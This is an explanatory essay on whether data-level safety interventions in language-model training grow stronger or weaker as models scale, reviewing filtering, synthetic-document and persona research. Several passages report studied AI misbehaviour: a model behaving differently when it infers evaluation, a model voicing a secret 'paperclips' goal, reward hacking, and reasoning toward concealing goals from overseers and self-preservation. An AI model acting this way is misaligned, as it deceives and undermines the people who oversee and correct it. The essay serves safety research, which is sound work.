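# Do safety interventions on training data work better or worse as language models become more capable?

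## What is being predicted, and how the effect is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the predictions improve. Most of the model's knowledge and much of its behavior come from this text, so developers can influence the model's safety by changing the text. For example, they can remove text that would help someone build a weapon, or add stories about AI systems that behave well. A data-level safety intervention is a change to the content of the training text that is meant to make the model safer.

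Researchers have tried many of these interventions, mostly on models much smaller than commercial models. Whether their results carry over depends on how the effect changes as models become more capable. There are two opposite predictions about that, and testing either one requires carefully defining "more capable" and "a bigger effect".

### Where the data goes in

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast mixed corpus, mostly web pages. Midtraining keeps the same objective but is shorter and uses selected documents, such as code, mathematics or better-written articles. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually by combining supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which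 it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

The term "midtraining" has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They use it for a phase that is shorter than pretraining, longer than fine-tuning, and still mixes in general text. Others use the term more loosely. For one of their comparisons in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama model on documents after it had already been post-trained as an assistant. The position of midtraining matters because the effect of safety data has to last through every later stage of training.

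*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) sorts earlier interventions into those that remove, rewrite or tag harmful text and those that add aligned text.

Removal is usually called filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted a model that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. Their program keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list and passes the rest to a small classifier. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material and drops those above a threshold. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of pretraining documents. Filtering can also apply to parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, keep the document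 but prevent the model from learning from individual medical words within it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option. They targeted what they call the alignment prior, the spread of good and bad behaviours that a model, before any post-training, draws on when asked to play an AI assistant.

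Rewriting keeps the facts and changes the framing. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a web page showing a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. A language model rewrote the page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful.

Labelling keeps harmful text in the training data but marks it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) scored each sentence or line of the training text automatically, then put a "good" marker in front of those above a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. The model learns from both. When developers use the model, they start the text with the "good" marker so that it produces text like the examples marked "good".

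Some of these methods, such as filtering out virology, are meant to limit what a model can do, while others, such as training on stories about honest AI systems, are meant to change what it tends to do. There is no particular reason to expect the effects of both kinds to change in the same way as models grow, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

### The two predictions

On the matching view, data-level interventions get stronger as models become more capable. Models are trained to fit their training text, and better models fit it more closely, so their behaviour should more faithfully reflect what developers put in or leave out.

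The generalization view is that safety interventions on training data weaken as models become more capable. More capable models draw inferences that go beyond their training documents, reason at length, and learn from whatever is in the prompt, so the choice of documents should determine less of their behavior.

Both predictions are about how an intervention's effect changes as models become more capable. An intervention could work well at every model size tested and still be less effective in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

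### What "more capable" can mean

A model can become more capable in at least four ways: more parameters, more training tokens, more post-training, or longer reasoning before each answer. A trend seen with one of these may not hold for another.

The effects of parameters and tokens are the hardest to separate. For a fixed amount of computation, the best model comes from roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Production systems use hundreds or thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Experiments tend to increase both parameters and tokens at once. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each at the compute-optimal length, so their largest model was also trained on the most text. Minder and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter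 model trained on 500 billion. Because tokens increased fivefold while parameters less than doubled, the growth they found in their intervention's effect could be due more to the tokens.

Holding one of them fixed doesn't fully solve this. Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each. This isolates parameters in one sense, but the smallest model was trained on about 1,800 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 130. The amount of intervention data (the dose) has a similar problem. If safety documents make up 1% of a corpus that then grows fivefold, researchers can keep the share at 1% by using five times as many documents, or keep the number fixed and let the share fall to 0.2%. Either choice is defensible, and the two can give different trends.

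More post-training makes a model more capable without adding parameters or pretraining data. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers midtrained a model on documents about aligned and misaligned AI and then imitated a production pipeline. On tests unlike the training data, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. This is evidence about capability gained through post-training, but it doesn't show how a larger model would respond to the same training.

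Longer reasoning does not change the model, only how much text it produces before it answers. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, offer a reason to treat it separately. They trained models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading crews to voyages, then tested them on cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew. A model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, so the training text had influenced its reasoning without determining its choice.

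A trend can also be misleading because researchers usually tune an intervention on one model and then try it on others. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a recipe tuned at 120 billion parameters that was not consistently effective at 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. Someone who tested only the two smaller sizes would report that the effect grows with scale, and someone who tested only the two larger ones might report that it shrinks. Most likely neither would have learned much about scale, because the recipe was tuned for the middle size.

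### Four measures of an effect

Suppose an intervention lowers the misalignment rate, the share of test cases in which a model takes the action that the test counts as misaligned, from *p*₀ to *p*₁. There are three common ways to express the change:

- in percentage points, *p*₀ − *p*₁;
- as a ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀, where a smaller number means a larger effect;
- in log-odds, ln(*p*₀/(1−*p*₀)) − ln(*p*₁/(1−*p*₁)).

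The odds *p*/(1−*p*) are the chance of misbehaviour divided by the chance of good behaviour. Taking the logarithm stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a large proportional change in the odds changes the percentage only slightly.

Now take an invented example. A small model goes from 40% misaligned to 30%, and a large one from 10% to 4%.

| Measure | Small model (40% → 30%) | Large model (10% → 4%) | As capability rises, the effect |
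|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 6 | shrinks |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.40 | grows |
| Log-odds | 0.44 | 0.98 | grows |

The same four numbers support the generalization view when the effect is measured in percentage points, and the matching view on the other two scales. The scales disagree because the models started from different rates. The large model started at 10%, so it could have equaled the small model's drop in points only by ceasing to misbehave entirely. An equal effect in log-odds would have lowered its rate to about 6.7%, and the rate fell further than that. When two models start from the same rate, all three measures rank them the same way.

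Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group than another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both the treatment and the grouping factor influence the outcome, the treatment's effect must differ between groups on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. So if capability and the intervention both affect the misalignment rate, the intervention's effect must vary with capability when measured in percentage points, as a ratio, or both. The question of whether the effect varies is therefore well-posed only if it specifies a scale.

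Ratios also depend on which outcome is counted. If we count aligned choices instead, the small model goes from 60% to 70% (a ratio of 1.17) and the large one from 90% to 96% (1.07), so the effect now appears smaller in the large model. The change in log-odds is the same size whichever outcome is counted. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds for the dispute between the two views, which is about how strongly the data influences behaviour. Percentage points are still the better measure for counting harms: in 1,000 such situations, the intervention prevents 100 bad choices by the small model and 60 by the large one. Log-odds also get noisy when misbehaviour is rare. With 100 test cases, a rate of 4% is only four cases, and two more would cut the large model's shift from 0.98 to 0.55.

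Override dose is the amount of contrary fine-tuning data, or contrary content in the prompt, needed to cancel an intervention's effect. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90% of the test cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones favouring the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the removed biology. These results are compatible because a small number of examples can flip a preference between two options that a model already understands, whereas missing knowledge has to be taught. Yet the same filtered models could use the removed knowledge when it appeared in the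 prompt, so an intervention can have a high override dose in fine-tuning and a low one in context.

Override dose can also move in the opposite direction from the other measures. A model that learns more from each safety document presumably learns more from each contrary one too. It could show a larger effect at first but need fewer contrary documents to lose it, in which case each view would be partly right.

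### Floor effects

A test can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a test offers two actions and a model is too weak to follow the scenario. The model picks at random, so it scores 50% misaligned both before and after the intervention. A larger model understands the scenario, so the intervention changes its score. The effect then appears to grow with model size, even though the only real difference may be in reading comprehension. This is called a floor effect, and it can make results seem to support the matching view even when matching has nothing to do with them.

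Rathi and Radford tried medical exam questions on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to give any signal, so they used those questions only at 1.8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues may have had the same problem in a less obvious form. On a set of moral dilemmas, starting their intervention at the beginning of pretraining beat adding it at the end by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. But all their training methods scored similarly at the smaller scale, as we would expect if the smaller model could barely understand the dilemmas.

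The scoring method can make a gradual change look abrupt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Some of those jumps turn into smooth curves when researchers measure the probability that a model gives to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. It is worth running the same check when an intervention seems to start working only at a certain model size.

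Researchers can guard against floors in several ways. Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining so that their models would know the test format. Baines and colleagues ran a more direct check on their smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters and showed almost no response to midtraining. Before fine-tuning on the task, the control version gave unreadable answers about 94% of the time, which looks like a floor. But after fine-tuning on examples of charter-following choices, the same model made such choices in 94% to 96% of test cases, so an inability to do the task doesn't explain why it failed to respond to the midtraining documents.

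## The argument that better models follow their data more closely

The matching view has a ready explanation for a small model that barely responds to midtraining documents: it has not fitted them closely enough. Written out in full, the argument behind this explanation has four premises:

1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data.
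2. Scale brings models closer to that minimum.
3. So in any given context, a better model behaves more like the data for that context.
4. So if developers change what the data shows AI assistants deciding, the change affects a better model more.

Premise 1 is a mathematical identity, and there is very good evidence for premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 are much less secure.

### Cross-entropy and scale

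A language model takes a context *x*, the text so far, and gives a probability *q*(*y*|*x*) to each possible next token *y*. Write *p*(*y*|*x*) for how often *y* follows *x* in the data. The cross-entropy in that context is the average of −ln *q* over the tokens that actually follow, so the model pays a high price for giving a low probability to a token that turns up. It splits into two parts:

−Σ *p* ln *q* = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

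The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true frequencies. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats.

Suppose that in stories where an operator orders an AI system to shut down, the system complies 90% of the time and resists 10%, and a single token determines the outcome. The entropy of that token is 0.325 nats. A model that assigns each outcome a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats, so its divergence is 0.368. A model that assigns 80% to compliance and 20% to resistance has a divergence of 0.037. A model that fits perfectly has a divergence of zero, but it still continues one story in ten with an AI that resists.

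The training loss is the entropy of the data plus the model's divergence from the data, averaged over all contexts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the entropy to information that affects the output but is missing from the context, such as a writer's taste. Adding information to the context can remove this entropy, but scale can reduce only the divergence.

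Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, measured how the divergence between model and data shrinks. For images, video and mathematics, they fitted the loss with a constant plus a term that falls as a power of model size or computation. They read the constant as the entropy of the data and the falling term as the divergence, which assumes an infinitely large model could match the data exactly. On images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect by this measure. They could not estimate the entropy of language, so their fit for language has no constant. In that fit, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the total loss by about 15%.

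It is still hard to say how much of the remaining loss is entropy. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), one standard formula fitted to models trained on code implies a substantial entropy floor, while another implies a floor near zero. Premise 2 holds either way, because the entropy depends only on the data. If two models predict the same text and one has a lower loss, its divergence must be lower by the same amount. But if current models are already close to the floor, there is little room left for them to match the data more closely.

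In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explain some of the improvement. The statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, so a model needs more data to detect longer links. In their theory, the distance over which a model can use earlier text grows as a power of the number of training tokens. They used two measured properties of the text, and no fitted parameters, to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. The prediction matched results from small models they trained on synthetic short stories and on Wikipedia articles.

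This gives the matching view a more concrete mechanism than "better fit". In a long document, the sentence that identifies a speaker as an AI assistant may come hundreds of tokens before the speaker makes a decision. A model that can't use text that far back can't treat the decision as an AI assistant's.

### What the average loss hides

Premise 3 infers a claim about each context from an average over all contexts, but a falling average is almost no evidence about very rare ones. Suppose an intervention affects one token in a million and the divergence there is 5 nats. That would be a severe error. The model might, for example, give a probability of 0.7% to a word that always comes next in the data. Yet correcting the error completely would lower the average loss by only 0.000005 nats. According to the language fit that Henighan and colleagues report, a model with 175 billion parameters has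 a loss of about 1.6 nats, and adding 8 million parameters would also lower it by 0.000005 nats.

There is some reason to think that larger models predict better even in rare contexts. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on individual images fell with model size in the same way as the average loss, and they expected this to hold for other kinds of data. But an AI system's choice about whether to deceive its developers may share much less with the rest of the web than an unusual photograph, which has most of its structure in common with other photographs, shares with them.

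Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested premise 3 more directly in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked models each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. They then checked whether the most common answer was right as often as the model gave it, for instance 70% of the time on questions where the model gave it 70% of the time. Base models, which have had no post-training, passed this test at sizes from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters when they answered in a word or a sentence.

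The proposed explanation is that pretraining corrects errors that are easy to fix. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, and training would probably have found it. The same reasoning should apply to a model that overstates how often AI assistants lie. But this depends on the questions resembling a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, which is uncertain for rare contexts. Even the smallest models were calibrated, so the results are evidence that behaviour matches the data, but not that the match improves with size.

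### How rare a document can be

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives the best evidence that a model's size affects whether it learns rare content. Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies that each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. When they held the mixture fixed and increased the model size, recall of the biographies stayed near zero up to a critical size and then jumped above 60%.

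The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of its training text, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times when biographies made up 20% of its training text.

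Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and it reaches the lowest loss by filling that capacity with whatever reduces loss most per unit. A rare fact reduces loss only a little, so a small model does better to learn more about ordinary web text. As the model grows, each additional unit of capacity used for web text reduces loss by less, until using it for the rare fact reduces loss more.

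By the same reasoning, if the loss on web text falls as *M*^−α, where *M* is the model's capacity, then the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as *M*^−(α+1). Given the measured value of α, the predicted exponent was 1.283, and the observed exponent was 1.152. At the observed value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families showed the same general pattern, though with different slopes, when Wikipedia page views were used as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data.

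For safety data, this means the same documents could have no effect on a small model but work on a larger one. That supports the view that better models follow their data more closely, but only near the threshold. Once a model has learned a fact, a larger one can't learn it much better. The threshold also applies to each fact separately, so how often each fact appears matters as well as the total amount of data. In one experiment, discarding almost half of the biographies raised recall from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining biography then appeared more often. Thousands of synthetic documents that all show an AI system accepting oversight repeat one message, which a small model can probably learn. It is more likely to miss the details, such as when an AI assistant should refuse an instruction from its own developer.

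The falling threshold is a problem for filtering. If a filter misses a few harmful documents, a larger model may learn what they contain even when a small model might learn nothing from them.

### From documents to the assistant's character

Another problem with premise 3 is that the data may not show anything for the context in question. A long enough stretch of text usually occurs only once in a corpus, as *Scaling Laws for Code* points out, so the corpus contains only one continuation of it. Most prompts that users write don't appear in the corpus at all. "What the data shows AI assistants deciding" therefore has to mean a pattern across many different documents, and the model has to treat a new prompt as another instance of that pattern.

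Models can do this even when the documents only describe a behaviour. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model applies a fact from its training text that the prompt does not supply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses two examples. In the first, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In the second, researchers trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

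Tice and colleagues propose that documents about AI systems affect a model's own behaviour through out-of-context learning. If larger models do this more reliably, the same documents should affect them more. But out-of-context learning goes beyond literally matching the data. A model that only reproduced the statistics of the Pangolin documents would write more English sentences about Pangolin. To answer in German, it has to turn a description into an action, so the matching view depends on a form of generalization.

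The persona selection model is an account of how that step works. To predict text well, a language model has to predict how different people and characters write and act, so during pretraining it learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. In the formal version of this account, pretraining produces a probability distribution over personas the assistant might have, and post-training updates it. Each training example shifts probability towards personas that would have given that answer. The assistant users meet comes from the updated distribution, which the prompt can shift further.

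This would explain why documents about AI systems can matter so much. They add to the characters that the assistant may resemble. Marks and colleagues give an example of an unwelcome character. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

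If post-training does work like Bayesian updating, a simplified case shows what happens to the effect of the documents. Suppose there are two personas, one aligned and one misaligned, that start with equal weight. Safety documents change the odds of misalignment from 1:1 to 1:4, and post-training then supplies evidence that divides the odds by 100. The final probability of the misaligned persona is about 1% without the documents and about 0.25% with them. Post-training shrinks the documents' effect from 30 percentage points to less than one, but leaves it at 1.39 in log-odds. The persona selection model therefore explains why the documents' effect would last, but not why it would grow with capability. For it to grow, better models would have to learn more from the same documents.

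In the Bayesian picture, documents can change the relative weight of two personas only if those personas would behave differently in them. An AI system that is really aligned and one that is pretending to be until it can safely act otherwise may behave identically in every story about a cooperative assistant. More examples of ordinary good behaviour would therefore not help much to distinguish them, even if the model fitted those examples perfectly. Developers could instead write stories in which an AI system has many good opportunities to betray people over many years and never does, which would count against at least the less patient pretenders.

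### When a closer match shrinks the effect

Even if premise 3 is true, premise 4 does not follow automatically. For example, safety documents might raise the share of AI assistants in the data who act well from 60% to 90%. A weak model that does not distinguish AI assistants well from other characters might give the AI-specific text a weight of 0.3 and text about everyone else a weight of 0.7. Its rate of good behaviour would rise by 9 percentage points. A better model that gives the AI-specific text a weight of 0.9 would improve by 27 points. The matching view predicts this larger gain, but the gain can never exceed 30 points, so it must level off as models improve.

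Now suppose the weak model instead fails to distinguish AI assistants in stories from AI assistants at work, and applies the lesson of the stories to both. A better model might learn that fiction and real deployments follow different patterns, and behave like the virtuous AI only when it is writing a story. It would fit the data better, but the intervention would have less effect on its real work. The paperclip example suggests that even a fairly capable model does not fully separate the two. Still, the developer would be relying on an error that further training may correct.

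A model that follows its data more closely also reproduces any unwanted text that remains there more closely. Adding good examples to a corpus leaves the bad ones in place, and a more capable model should be better at recognizing the contexts where the bad ones apply. Such a context can be as narrow as the year given in a prompt. "The persona selection model" describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the evil one when they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

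The results of Tice and colleagues are also hard to explain if a model's misalignment rate is just the share of misaligned choices in the relevant text. Their aligned documents cut the rate from 45% to 9%. If the rate worked that way, the new documents would have to outnumber the existing ones four to one, and adding about the same number of documents about misaligned AI should have raised the rate from 45% to 89%. It rose to 51%, and it did not change on questions about topics that the synthetic documents did not cover. One possible explanation is that the model, when asked to act as an AI assistant, did not treat the misaligned systems as the same kind of character. Premises 1 to 3 do not predict which set of documents should have the larger effect.

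### Post-training changes the target

This argument applies to models trained only to predict their pretraining text, which developers rarely release. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy objective but applies it to a much narrower set of texts, mostly conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize a score rather than to match a target text. After either kind of training, a more capable model may fit its latest training objective more closely and its pretraining data less closely.

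Post-training can make a model's predictions follow its data less closely, even in text that is not the assistant's own. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. On heads the assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and on tails it would have to work out how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%, as a good predictor of coin flips should. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically damaged the calibration of base models. Reasoning before the answer damaged it too, even in base models.

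Much of what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers extracted these vectors from early pretraining checkpoints and added them to the post-trained model. The vectors still strengthened the same traits, so post-training had kept the earlier representation of character and changed how strongly the model expressed it.

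Whether safety documents keep their influence may therefore depend on how post-training affects the characters they created. Minder and colleagues, who added first-person moral reflections to pretraining documents, found that the benefits shrank when they fine-tuned on ordinary assistant answers. The benefits were larger when the fine-tuning answers came from the same persona as the reflections. They also found that the benefits grew with scale, but in models that had only a modest amount of post-training.

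Commercial developers are increasing post-training as well as pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would make finished models less similar to their base models. However, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide. If they are right about the long run, larger base models could learn more from safety documents while the assistants built from them show less of the effect.

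## The argument that better models generalize past their data

A model can fit its training text closely and still behave in ways the text did not determine. At least four mechanisms could make this more common as models become more capable, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Evidence in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or a pattern of behaviour from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat this as Bayesian updating, the same process by which training examples shift probability between personas in the persona selection model. In log-odds, the updates add up:

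log-odds of misbehaviour = log-odds with an empty prompt + evidence from the examples

A safety intervention lowers the first term. For instance, the fall from 45% to 9% that Tice and colleagues measured is a shift of 2.1 nats. Suppose someone then fills the prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving. If each example provides 0.1 nats of evidence to a small model, 21 examples cancel the intervention and return the model to 45%. If each provides 0.5 nats to a large model, it takes only five. The intervention is equally strong in both models when the prompt is empty, but overriding it in the large model takes about a quarter as many examples.

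The figures per example are invented, and the calculation assumes that the documents shift both models by the same amount, which is false on the matching view. If the large model's shift were also five times as big, at 10.5 nats, cancelling it would again take 21 examples. The result therefore depends on whether the evidence per example grows faster with capability than the shift does. The calculation also assumes that the documents change only the starting point, but documents about an AI system that sees other assistants misbehave and does not join in might also reduce how much each example counts.

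The last assumption is that every example counts as much as the one before, which is probably false. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 questions with answers that, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist would give. The evidence from *N* examples grew as γ*N*^(1−α), which is slower than *N* itself. Here γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. The number of examples needed to cancel a shift of *s* nats is then

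*N* = (*s*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Diminishing returns widen the gap between the two models. If 1−α is 0.5, and γ is 0.1 for the small model and 0.5 for the large one, the small model needs 441 examples and the large one needs 18. Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the starting log-odds by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. The effects of this shift and of the examples were roughly additive. Their formula predicted the number of examples at which each behaviour took over, with a correlation of 0.97.

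Two results from Arora and colleagues favour the generalization view. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, post-training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from the prompt. In toy models with up to 114 million parameters, trained on artificial sequences, fine-tuning shifted the starting probabilities more slowly in the larger models. If safety documents work the same way, assuming an equal shift at both sizes overstates the shift in the large model. But this extrapolates a long way from toy models.

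The argument's weakest assumption is that larger models get more out of each example. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters weigh evidence about a coin. They gave each model a record of earlier tosses, then new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the earlier belief was worth. A belief based on 64 tosses should be worth 64, but it was worth 20 to 53 when the prompt listed every toss and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The experiment compares two pieces of evidence within a prompt, so it does not directly measure how models weigh a prompt against their training, but it is some evidence against the idea that larger models are better Bayesians. Reasoning helped much more than size. When a model first wrote out the counts, the 64 tosses were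 worth 58 to 67 in either format. How much a model gets out of each example may therefore depend more on how long it reasons than on how large it is.

Training may also have an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, when challenged, models abandoned facts supplied in the prompt more easily than facts learned through training on documents.

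Post-training supplies contrary evidence too, and usually far more of it than a prompt can hold. The AI Futures Project uses this point in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a reply to people who fear that writing about evil AI will produce evil AI. It thinks this can happen, but usually only when the text is extremely salient and little post-training follows. It cites an experiment in which a tendency to cheat on tasks partly survived training on answer formats, but dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour. The same reasoning should apply to stories about good AI, which is less reassuring because post-training could weaken their influence too.

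### Working out what the documents leave out

If a developer removes every text in which an AI system deceives its overseers, a capable model can still reconstruct the idea. It needs only a goal and the knowledge that overseers modify systems whose goals they dislike and that people act on what they believe. From these it can infer that hiding its goal would help achieve it. A developer could not remove those premises without removing much of what the model knows about people. The model can arrive at self-preservation and the pursuit of power in much the same way, since almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that is still running and has more resources.

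One critic of the work by Tice and colleagues objected that better documents might remove the misbehaviour that models pick up from odd parts of the corpus, but not the misbehaviour that follows from having goals at all. The second kind, the critic argued, might appear only once a system was capable of taking over.

The best reply is that this sort of reasoning finds means to a goal but doesn't supply the goal, so if training has supplied the right values, better reasoning won't undermine them. Someone who cares about honesty can see that a lie would be useful and still not tell it. Likewise, in many of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues used, an AI system considers the misaligned action, discusses why it is tempting, and declines to take it.

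A researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, argues that giving a model the right values is harder than it sounds because alignment generalizes less well than capability. Almost any training task, even a badly designed one, rewards capability, but training rewards alignment only where the designers have measured it precisely. A truly well-meaning model might even score slightly worse, for instance if it pauses to question whether solving ten million calculus problems is worthwhile.

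Models also tend to correct their own errors in capability. A model might wrongly learn that answers involving logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If this makes its simulation of a bridge fail, it can trace the failure to that belief and correct it. A model that has learned to value making people dependent on it, along with being kind to them, gets no similar sign of error, and if it examines its values, it judges them by the values it already has.

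This argument supports the claim that flaws in a model's values would persist and do more damage as the model becomes more capable, but it is weaker support for the claim that data-level interventions lose their effect. The documents, including their errors, could influence a capable model's values as much as a weak one's, and the lack of outside correction would also help preserve whatever the documents got right.

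One study suggests that extra reasoning does little to undo what models learn from documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on synthetic documents that assert false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then told a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to think critically about its answers, for up to about 1,200 tokens. More thinking made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training does not teach models to question their own beliefs, but future training might. They also studied facts rather than values, and a model may have more reason to argue itself out of a value that obstructs its task than out of a false belief about oven temperature.

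### Generalizing in the direction developers want

Generalization can also extend a lesson that developers intended. If documents explain why an AI system should accept oversight, a more capable model should be better at applying the explanation to cases the documents don't cover. The 2026 studies that Baines and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, training on documents about a constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave) improved conduct on tests that the training had not covered, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In others, the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, or weakened when a model had to resist active pressure.

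*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows how documents can appear to work and still fail to control what a model learns later. The paper studies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned much more broadly. A training prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment, apparently because the model no longer connects hacking with being bad.

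Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from documents. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking, and kept approving when another model argued against it. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to hack. It ended up more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents or the protective prompt, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for those models. The prompt, however, kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack.

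In another experiment, Jose and Stastny did steer what models learned, using documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances. Models that learned to hack then adopted those stances. They conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the association between cheating and being a bad character. They tested only one model size, so this is not evidence of a trend with scale. But if larger models have stronger existing associations, documents that have to override one would become less effective as models grow, while documents that add one might not.

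### Recognizing a document as synthetic

Some text is more reliable than other text, and a model that can tell the difference should predict better. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) proposed that models may learn to do this during training, and so learn more from documents that look trustworthy. A capable model might then recognize safety documents as machine-written and learn from them only what machine-written safety documents are like. Similarly, Roger Dearnaley, who has argued for years that developers should put examples of aligned AI into pretraining, has remarked that simple, obviously synthetic stories seem more likely to work on small models. For very capable models, he recommends realistic documents that explain why an AI system should be aligned.

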